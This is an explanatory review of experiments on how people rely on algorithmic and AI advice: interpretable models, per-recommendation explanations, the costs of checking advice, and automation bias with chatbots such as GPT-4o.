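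price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $200,000.

One pricing formula values an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,000 square feet at $1.5 million. A black box, a model that shows its output but not how it got there, could give the same price. A buyer with the black box can only accept or doubt that price, while a buyer with the formula can see that a third bathroom adds $350,000, as much as 350 square feet of floor space, and ask whether that makes sense.

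An interpretable model can also use curves. In a generalised additive model, each input has its own graph, and the prediction is the sum of the values read off the graphs. A model of bicycle rentals might add 60 bikes for a warm day and subtract 40 for rain.

Keeping a model simple enough to understand can make it somewhat less accurate. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares a generalised additive model, which is interpretable, with a black box. Given a random case where the event happened and another where it did not, the black box scored the first higher 91.7% of the time and the interpretable model 90.0%. With a gap that small, the interpretable model could still lead to better decisions if people followed it noticeably more.

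### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is an early and much-cited test of whether people follow a model more closely when they can understand it. In its first experiment, 1,250 Americans estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Four groups had help from a model, and a fifth had none. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and square feet) or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. All four versions gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test, and every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment.

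After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new one, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best, so they understood it. But their own estimates were as far from its predictions as those of people who had the eight-input black box. The two-input group said they were slightly more confident in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, so here too stated trust did not match adherence.

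People with a model were more accurate than people without one, but on ordinary apartments they would have been even more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided all the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants. The small difference in confidence did not reappear in that repeat. The main result also held among about 1,000 people who priced the apartments before seeing the model, which let the researchers measure how much weight people gave its advice.

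In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's eight-input formula were the worst at predicting what the model would do, strayed furthest from its advice and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same both times.

### Missing the model's mistakes

A visible formula should at least help people notice when a model goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this using a flaw that the formula shows: it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. They made up a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet. The two extra bathrooms raise its predicted price by $700,000.

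People who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who could not. The result was similar for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. People with no model estimated its price best, people with a black-box model did worse, and people who could see the formula did worst.

The researchers suspected that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. People who understood the formula had also just written down a high guess of the model's prediction, which may have raised their own estimate. In the experiment where participants first priced every apartment alone, those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model.

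A fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and warned half of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated prices. With the warning, people corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a reliable difference. The test favored the warning, since it appeared only for apartments that the model overpriced. A real warning system would also flag some unusual cases that the model gets right, and people might then override good advice.

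The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, so they had no financial reason to study a formula. Those with the two-input version could see six facts that it ignored, and may have thought it crude. Later studies have tested interpretability with other tasks and with pay for performance. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) gave people an interactive prediction task and varied how interpretable the AI was. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust* reports that interpretability had no significant effect on trust, measured by how much weight participants gave the AI's advice.

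### Stock allocation at Tapestry

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. Employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of these decisions, they received recommendations from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received recommendations from a hard-to-follow machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

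When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often than the interpretable model's, and made better decisions with them. The two models performed similarly, so the difference came largely from how people used the advice. Sara Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school, reports that stores ran out of stock more often and sold less when allocators overruled the interpretable model.

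DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. They concluded that allocators overestimated how well they understood the interpretable model and rejected its recommendations as a result. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting.

Suppose a store sold 6, 10 and 20 handbags in the last three weeks, and a model weights those weeks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends sending 14. An allocator who sees the calculation notices that the 20 raised the figure. She decides that a coachload of tourists must have come in that week and sends 8. Unless she knows about the tourists, she has ignored the best evidence that demand is rising. If a black box had recommended 14, she would have had no single number to dispute.

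According to the interviews, allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and they took this as a sign that it was sound. That inference is reasonable if the colleagues would have rejected a bad model, but merely inviting them to a few meetings would not have improved the model's advice.

The experiment can't separate the two reasons, because the model that allocators could not question was also the one their colleagues had worked on. An interpretable model developed with those colleagues might have done just as well. The models also used different data. An allocator who knew that the three-week average ignored a coming holiday had good reason to adjust its recommendation, although the overrides did harm overall.

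### Models that seem too simple for the task

People may also think a three-week average is a poor tool for a difficult job. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, tested the effect of such impressions while keeping the advice the same. In the experiment, 509 people saw ten periods of sales for each of ten products and forecast the next period. They then received an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy.

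One group learned only that an algorithm had made the forecasts. Another learned that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods. A third learned that it was a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, and received the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts. The forecasts were identical in all three groups. Demand varied randomly around a constant level, so the plain average was the best possible forecast.

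| What people learned about the algorithm | How well they felt they understood it (1 to 7) | Weight on advice | Average error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 0.49 | 111 |
| It takes an average | 6.36 | 0.36 | 135 |
| It is a neural network | 4.64 | 0.56 | 107 |

The people who understood the algorithm best gave it the least weight and made the largest errors. Copying the algorithm would have cut the average error to 66. People who learned about the neural network gave its advice more weight than those who learned nothing about it, but the gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

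Haubitz and colleagues also asked people who knew the method to rate it from 1 (too simple for the task) to 7 (too complex), with 4 meaning about right. The averaging method scored 3.02 and the neural network 4.55. Below 4, each further point towards "too simple" was associated with a drop of about 0.15 in the weight people put on the advice. Above 4, the weight barely changed, so people did not discount advice from a model because they found it too complex. Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, it made no further difference which of the two methods people had read about.

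People gave their ratings after making their forecasts, so some may have called the method too simple as a way to justify having ignored it. That can't explain the gap between the groups, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

Haubitz and colleagues asked 450 students in an operations management course about algorithms that advised them, and about 95% wanted to know how such an algorithm reached its answers. The students then chose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit, with advice from an algorithm that picked the parts with the most value for their weight. Its advice was the best possible in every round, yet students who learned how it worked followed it less often than those who did not. The researchers ran the study because an equipment manufacturer had made its stock-planning tool transparent, expecting planners to follow it more. The planners liked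 the transparency, but nobody had tested whether it changed their decisions.

Simplicity is a poor guide to accuracy in these tasks. When demand fluctuates around a steady level, a more elaborate method can't forecast it better than a plain average. Nothing in the sales figures gave participants in the forecasting experiment a reason to doubt an average, so they apparently reacted to how the method sounded.

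### Showing people the model before they choose it

The experiments so far gave people advice and measured how closely they followed it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are more willing to choose a model when they can see how it works. They adapted the experiment in which Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust a model's forecasts. Their 280 participants used the time, the type of day and the weather to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

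The model was a generalised additive model whose forecasts were off by about 80 bikes on average. All the participants knew this figure, and about half also saw graphs of how each of the six inputs affected the forecast. Of the 180 people who had to choose between the model and their own predictions, 63.9% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. That gap could easily be due to chance, because with so few people the results are consistent with anything from a drop in use of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. In the same experiment, letting people adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

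People who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors, 109 bikes on average compared with 116 for the others. Their errors were smaller whether they could change the forecasts freely, within a limit or not at all, but the overall difference could still be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that confirming an effect this small would take about 1,300 participants. The graphs may have taught people something about bicycle rentals that improved their own predictions, whether or not they followed the forecasts. In a trial run for the apartment experiments, people who had seen the two-input formula also began to make estimates closer to the model's before they saw its prediction, apparently because they had learned what a bathroom and a square foot were worth.

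The test of transparency was weak in some respects. Participants saw the graphs once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not check whether anyone studied them. The graphs showed how the model behaves in general, so anyone deciding whether to trust its forecast for a rainy Tuesday evening would have had to do the calculation themselves. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that a tool that let people change the weather and see how the forecast changed might have had more effect.

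### The kinds of understanding that raise use

Describing the model increased its use in only one of these experiments, and it seems to have done so by making the model look capable of the task. Few participants could have judged from the calculations whether the neural network was any good. Approval from colleagues may have worked in a similar way at Tapestry. A description or a colleague's approval can reassure people about a bad model as easily as about a good one.

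Suppose a planner expects to sell 900 units of a product and the true figure is 1,000. A plain average forecasts 980, a badly trained neural network forecasts 840, and the planner gives each forecast the weight that Haubitz and colleagues found.

| Advice | Planner's error if the method is hidden (weight 0.49) | Planner's error if the method is disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, 980 | 61 | 71 (weight 0.36) |
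| Neural network, 840 | 129 | 134 (weight 0.56) |

Disclosure makes the planner worse off with either model, because the planner then gives less weight to good advice and more weight to bad advice. This example ignores the possibility that people might learn to discount forecasts as poor as the network's once they had seen some.

Evidence from the clothing chain Zara suggests that understanding the results of their own decisions helps people more than understanding the model. Zara's managers receive recommended prices for clearance sales and can set different ones. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, examines why managers departed from the recommendations. IESE Business School, where one of the two works, reports that when Zara showed managers the revenue they had earned and made the figures easier to interpret, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow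 it more. The data came from seven sales campaigns, so other changes between campaigns may have contributed. Revenue figures, unlike a description of a neural network, depend on how good the advice is, so a manager whose overrides earn more than the recommended prices would have earned can learn to keep overriding.

Interpretable models remain useful for purposes other than persuading people to follow their advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their misleading apartments because they could see in the formula how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, and they note that a black box would have needed much more detailed testing. A court can likewise check that a model for bail decisions does not use race or a proxy for it. The person doing such a check has time to study the model and is looking for faults. A clinician with a patient waiting is less able to do this, and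 may benefit more from a warning that the patient is unlike the ones the model handles well.

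## Explanations of single recommendations

Many models are too complicated for anyone to follow as a whole, so designers often attach an explanation to each recommendation instead.

### One recommendation explained four ways

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave medical students GPT-4o's advice on exam questions about which drug to prescribe. One question was about a 68-year-old man who once had a heart attack. His LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, is somewhat above target, and his triglycerides, another blood fat, are far above it. GPT-4o gave a 70% chance that the right drug was atorvastatin, which mainly lowers cholesterol, and 30% that it was fenofibrate, which mainly lowers triglycerides.

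The last row of this table summarises GPT-4o's own explanation. The other rows are invented examples of other kinds of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Inputs that counted most | The heart attack counted most towards atorvastatin, then the LDL cholesterol. The triglycerides counted towards fenofibrate. |
| Similar past cases | Of the ten most similar patients on record, seven received atorvastatin. |
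| What would have changed the answer | Without the heart attack, the recommendation would have been fenofibrate. |
| A paragraph from a language model | The patient is at very high risk, so lowering LDL comes first, and statins have a proven benefit. Fenofibrate can be added if triglycerides stay high. |

Some methods find which inputs counted most by removing an input and measuring how the output changes. Others use Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model gives atorvastatin 20% with neither the heart attack nor the LDL level, 50% with only the heart attack, 30% with only the LDL level and 70% with both. The heart attack adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 35. The LDL level adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the 50-point rise from 20% to 70%.

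A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the paragraph is not a record of how it chose the drug. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness, how well an explanation reflects the model's computation, from plausibility, how much sense it makes to people. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can give people unjustified confidence, and even a faithful one doesn't settle whether the recommendation is right. GPT-4o also wrote that fenofibrate works especially well against very high triglycerides, so the same paragraph could have ended by recommending fenofibrate.

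### Persuasion and discernment

An explanation can persuade people to follow more of all advice, right or wrong, and it can improve their discernment, so that they follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong. The overall effect is

net change in accuracy = a × (gain when the model is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when the model is wrong),

where a is the share of cases in which the model is right. If a model is more accurate than the people it advises, persuasion alone can make this positive.

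### Medical students and GPT-4o

Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 students in their clinical years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student answered 15 questions, each with five possible drugs, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice, and divided the points again. Students earned more for accurate answers, and the researchers also donated more to a patients' charity. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, while the students had averaged 61.7% on an opening quiz.

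The researchers randomly decided who saw explanations. They measured accuracy as the percentage a student finally gave to the right drug.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| GPT-4o wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The net effect is a gain of 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points, which matches the paper's figure. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 44% of the time.

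Some accounts of this experiment give different numbers because an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, summarised the effects as a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. Those figures imply a net gain of only 1.9 points, not the 3.2 stated in the draft. The 3.2 comes from a gain of 6.0 and a loss of 4.4 in the draft's results. The 4.3 and 4.6 match its figures for two other outcomes, one about trust in GPT-4o and one about confidence, so they may have been included in the summary by mistake.

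Explanations raised students' average accuracy from about 68% to 71%. The net gain came from persuading students to follow GPT-4o more often, which helped because GPT-4o was more accurate than they were. Students who simply copied its answers would have scored about 73%.

Khanna and colleagues had expected that stating GPT-4o's uncertainty would limit the harm from wrong advice. Half of the students saw advice like "70% atorvastatin, 30% fenofibrate", and the other half saw only the first choice. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points in the first group and 3.1 in the second, though the difference between these drops could be due to chance. The group that saw percentages still scored higher when the advice was wrong, with 11.6% when given explanations compared with 7.3% for the group that saw one drug.

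### Acting as if the model were more accurate

Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate each student seemed to think GPT-4o was. They asked what accuracy would justify the student's change of mind, if the student combined the evidence correctly. With five options, and wrong advice equally likely to name any of the other four drugs, the formula is

final odds = first odds × 4m / (1 − m),

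where m is the model's accuracy.

Suppose a student first gives a drug 30% and GPT-4o then recommends it. At the true accuracy of 73%, the student should move to 82%. A student who moves to 95% is acting as if GPT-4o were right about 92% of the time. (The paper's own example says that moving from 30% to 85% implies an accuracy of about 85%, but its formula gives 77%.)

| Accuracy implied by students' answers | Without explanation | With explanation |
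|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Khanna and colleagues emphasise that 88.2% is 15.2 points above the true accuracy. But students without explanations were already 10.9 points above it, so explanations account for only about 4 of the 15 points. Some of that rise may also be reasonable. If the paragraph reminds a student of a treatment target they had forgotten, they have a good reason to change their answer, but the formula counts the whole change as trust in GPT-4o.

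### Who benefits and who is misled

Explanations did the most harm when students who had started with the right answer received wrong advice. These students chose the right drug in the end 35.7% of the time without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Students who started with a wrong answer and received right advice ended with the right drug 74.6% of the time without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

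This suggests explaining recommendations only to less able people. Khanna and colleagues calculate that giving explanations only to the less accurate half of doctors would raise accuracy by 4.7 points and be worth 43% more than giving them to everyone. But the calculation applies the 4.7 points to all diagnoses, even though half the doctors would see no explanations and gain nothing. Across all doctors, the gain would be about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining to everyone.

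Other medical experiments also find that wrong explanations do harm, but their results differ on who is most at risk. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations from a language model with members of the public and primary care doctors diagnosing skin conditions. Members of the public did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, while experienced doctors benefited either way. In the drug experiment, wrong advice with an explanation did the most harm to the more accurate students who were unsure of themselves. Being able to check an explanation against the picture of the skin may protect experienced doctors better than uncertain knowledge of drugs protects students.

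The benefit of correct explanations is less consistent than the harm of wrong ones. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy, but correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

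### Reasons for a car's price

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested explanations from a newer model, GPT-5.1, with 240 people with experience buying used cars. Each person saw 16 listings and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. The model judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Participants saw either the overall verdict or all three verdicts, with or without written explanations. The researchers chose listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, as judged by independent car experts.

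| Share of correct decisions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised appropriate reliance, which Mishra and colleagues measured as the share of correct decisions, by 2.1 and 3.8 points. The combined effect was barely statistically significant. People followed right advice more often with explanations (74.6%) than without (69.9%). They overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), so there is no sign that explanations helped them spot the model's mistakes. Always following the model's advice would have given 75% correct decisions, more than any group achieved.

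Showing the separate verdicts had a similar effect, but only when the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict. In those cases, people followed correct advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. They seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the advice was right. But the researchers chose the listings so that the model was right equally often whether the verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share errors.

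Showing the verdicts did not change what people did when the verdicts disagreed. Participants saw the conflict, but the screen did not show what it meant for the reliability of the advice.

### Evidence alongside an explanation

An explanation tells people why a model gave its answer, whereas evidence lets them check the answer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build, with an AI's help. Participants saw the AI's verdict and its stated certainty, and could open two evidence documents. One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the AI's level of certainty. For each claim, participants chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

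The AI was right on half of the claims. People followed its verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, a much larger gap than in the car study. The two kinds of explanation made no reliable difference to how often people followed right or wrong advice. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Choosing "do more research" is also easier than declaring the AI wrong, which may explain part of the difference from the car study.

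Explanations reduced how much people read. Without a written explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Some participants described using explanations as summaries of the evidence, and others said that comparing the explanations with the evidence helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. Reading less seems to have done no harm here, but it could if an explanation misrepresented a document the person hadn't opened.

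### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In the experiments above, explanations did little to help people reject wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because finding the mistake takes more effort than it seems to be worth, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough.

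If a mistake costs someone $1 and the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, a check that catches every mistake is worth 25 cents on average.

| Task | Effort of working out the answer | Effort of checking the explanation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 cents | 10 cents | Check, with or without an explanation |
| Hard, with a clear explanation | 60 cents | 10 cents | Check the explanation |
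| Hard, with a difficult explanation | 60 cents | 50 cents | Accept the advice unchecked |

The explanation reduces over-reliance only in the second case. If a mistake cost $4, a check would be worth $1, and people should check in all three cases.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. The researchers suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations did not make the AI's answer much easier to check.

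Even an easy check is worth doing only if it reveals enough mistakes. If the check in the second row of the table caught only three in ten of the AI's errors, it would be worth 7.5 cents, less than the 10 cents it costs. Mistakes are easy to find in a suggested route through a maze, because anyone can trace it and see whether it reaches the exit. The same is true of a quotation that a reader can find in the source, or a calculation with every step written out. By contrast, every sentence in a paragraph about atorvastatin can be true when the drug is the wrong choice. A forecast of next month's sales is harder still to check, because the actual figures aren't known until the month is over.

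The account may also explain why so many people used the evidence in the fact-checking experiment. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, and only three of the 208 participants opened none of them. In an earlier study they cite, an AI gave links to outside sources, and people clicked at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

### Asking for an explanation

A designer can let people ask for explanations instead of explaining every recommendation. People are most likely to ask when the advice looks odd. In *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence* (2024), Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues studied this in an experiment based on an online rental market. People followed a surprising recommendation less when it looked like a loss than when it looked like a gain. The drop was smaller when the adviser was an AI than when it was a person. Seeking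 an explanation had only a limited effect on whether people followed the advice.

Explanations on request are therefore an unreliable way to win people over to surprising advice. They could still save time, because people would read reasons only when they had doubts. But wrong advice often looks ordinary, so it may not raise doubts. A shop manager who expects to sell 100 units may question a forecast of 300 but accept a forecast of 105, even if a festival is about to double demand.

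### Showing facts instead of a recommendation

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose leaving out the recommendation. Their algorithm instead picks a few facts about each case for a person who has no time to read them all. It might show a hiring manager three points from a long application. The manager can check these facts and combine them with private information. Even an unreliable algorithm can't invent facts, because it only selects from those in the file.

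The best facts to show in an explanation depend on what people assume about the facts left out. Guo and Spiess compare a naive reader, who assumes that the selection itself carries no information, with a sophisticated reader, who also asks why the algorithm chose those facts.

Suppose a naive reader values a typical home at $300,000 and assumes a home is typical in every respect the algorithm doesn't mention. One home differs from the typical home only in being next to a motorway, which lowers its value by $60,000, so the motorway is the best single fact to show. A second home is also next to the motorway, but its large garden adds $40,000 and its new kitchen adds $20,000, so its true value is $300,000.

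| Fact shown about the second home | Naive reader's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Garden | $340,000 | $40,000 |
| Kitchen | $320,000 | $20,000 |
| None | $300,000 | $0 |

If the algorithm can show only one fact, it does best to show none, because adding true but incomplete information can lead to a worse decision. A sophisticated reader would also learn something from the lack of facts, since the algorithm would have shown the motorway if nothing had offset it.

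Guo and Spiess prove that the best rule for choosing which facts to show sophisticated readers can be too hard to compute, and that it can do arbitrarily badly if readers turn out to be naive. They recommend designing for naive readers, because sophisticated readers do at least as well with the same facts. A simple method that repeatedly adds the most useful remaining fact often works well.

They tested this method in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss from wrong decisions by more than half, compared with always showing the same ones. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price.

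The simulation involved no human readers. The algorithm in the model also has all the information that determines the right decision, which a real one rarely has. Finally, Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing. But a property website that earns a commission could mislead buyers using only true facts, by showing the garden and the kitchen and leaving out the motorway.

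## Following wrong advice, and ways to prevent it

People often accept wrong advice because they have no answer of their own to compare it with. Psychologists studied this long before chatbots and called it automation bias. People with this bias don't scrutinize an automated aid enough, so they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

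Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe a broader habit called cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, people hand over part of a task, such as a sum to a calculator, and keep thinking about the rest. Shaw and Nave suggest that a fluent, confident answer seems authoritative, so people feel less of the doubt that would normally make them stop and think. Accepting the answer also saves effort, and checking seems pointless after a long run of correct answers.

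### When not checking is reasonable

Sometimes checking really is pointless. As with checking an explanation, it pays only if the errors it is likely to catch would cost more than the check itself. People can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to an AI, assumes that each extra unit of checking finds fewer errors than the one before. Suppose one minute of checking finds half of the errors, three minutes find three-quarters and nine minutes find 90%. With the cost of an error expressed in minutes of work, the best checking time is

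√(error rate × cost of an error) − 1 minutes,

or zero if that is negative.

| Error rate | Best checking time if an error costs 100 minutes | Best checking time if an error costs 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 4% | 1 minute | 19 minutes |
| 1% | None | 9 minutes |

If a model is wrong 1% of the time and each error wastes 100 minutes, the best policy is to accept all its recommendations. All the errors get through, but they affect only 1% of cases. If a model is wrong 4% of the time, a one-minute check still leaves errors in 2% of cases.

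A person may also check advice enough for their own interests but too little for someone else's. Suppose a missed error gives a clinician 100 minutes of extra work and does the patient harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes of work. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the clinician would accept its advice rather than spend nine minutes checking it, but the patient would want the check. The worked example in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* includes a similar conflict, because the employer has more at stake than the worker.

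The calculation also requires an error rate, which people rarely know. Someone who has seen 100 right answers in a row can be 95% sure only that the error rate is below about 3%, and only for questions like those 100. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so checking a very accurate model can cost more than checking a less accurate one. The paper also warns that the number of cases matters. If AI tools triple the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications.

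### A chatbot that was right or wrong by design

In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave tested how readily people accept a chatbot's answers. They publicly registered their predictions beforehand. Participants solved seven puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short reason each time.

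In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of them. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right, 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, 14 points fewer (the paper's summary gives 15). People with access did not consult the chatbot on nearly half of the puzzles, and these averages include those puzzles.

When people in this paper's first experiment consulted the chatbot about a puzzle, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time and its right answers 92.7% of the time. Across all three experiments, including the groups who worked under time pressure or for pay, people followed its wrong answers 73.2% of the time when they consulted it. They rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

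Neither figure measures how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind most easily, so some participants who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. They can't be identified because participants did not record an answer before consulting the chatbot. Some may also have read its reasons and found them convincing, rather than following it without thinking. The 14-point fall is a better measure of the harm.

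Participants were more confident in their answers with the chatbot than without it (77.0% versus 65.3% on average), and their confidence did not reliably fall when they had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after each puzzle, participants were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. People who said they trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, while those who did better on a short intelligence test followed them less.

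Following the chatbot could still be sensible. Access to it raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 14.3 points when it was wrong, so access improves average accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Their participants had no reason to expect a chatbot that was wrong about half the time.

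### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot for all but one puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the chatbot, time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

| People who consulted the chatbot at least twice | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 80.0% solved | 71.3% solved |
| Chatbot wrong | 20.4% solved | 12.1% solved |

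People under time pressure with a good chatbot did better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot, though those who chose to use the chatbot may differ from those who did not. People did not consult the chatbot more often under time pressure, and they followed its wrong answers about as often as they did without it (72.3% compared with 74.6%). When the chatbot was wrong, people under time pressure rejected its answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases.

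In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and was told after each puzzle whether the answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. It also followed more of the chatbot's right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so it became better at telling good advice from bad.

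Pay and feedback did not remove the harm from wrong advice. People in this group solved the puzzle correctly 64.2% of the time without the chatbot, but only 45.5% of the time when the chatbot was wrong. The experiment can't show whether pay or feedback helped more. People learned from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes, which they may not have suspected.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

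In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer when they don't know. Participants answered six questions about details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline. The researchers chose details that a weaker language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 were often right on five of the six.

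In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with 310 new people, those without the AI declined 44% and those with it declined 3%. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI were right 9.2% of the time, and people without it 27.5%. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without. Since people with the AI gave more answers but fewer right ones, some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out.

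In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. In the experiment that repeated this rule before every question, people with the AI declined 8% of questions and were right on 16%. At those rates, they would lose about 36 cents over the six questions. People without the AI declined 41% and were right on 27%, which would lose them about 3 cents.

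The prospect of pay did make people ask the AI less often, and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%. It made no difference to the accuracy of people without the AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically and the results were similar. (One sentence in the paper says that pay helped only when the AI was unavailable, but its figures show the reverse.)

Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments did not know that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. If they expected it to be right 80% of the time, answering was a better bet than declining, so their behaviour could have been sensible delegation. The researchers argue that it can't have been, because the advice was so often wrong. The experiments show that people could not tell the advice was bad, and the researchers note that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is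 usually right.

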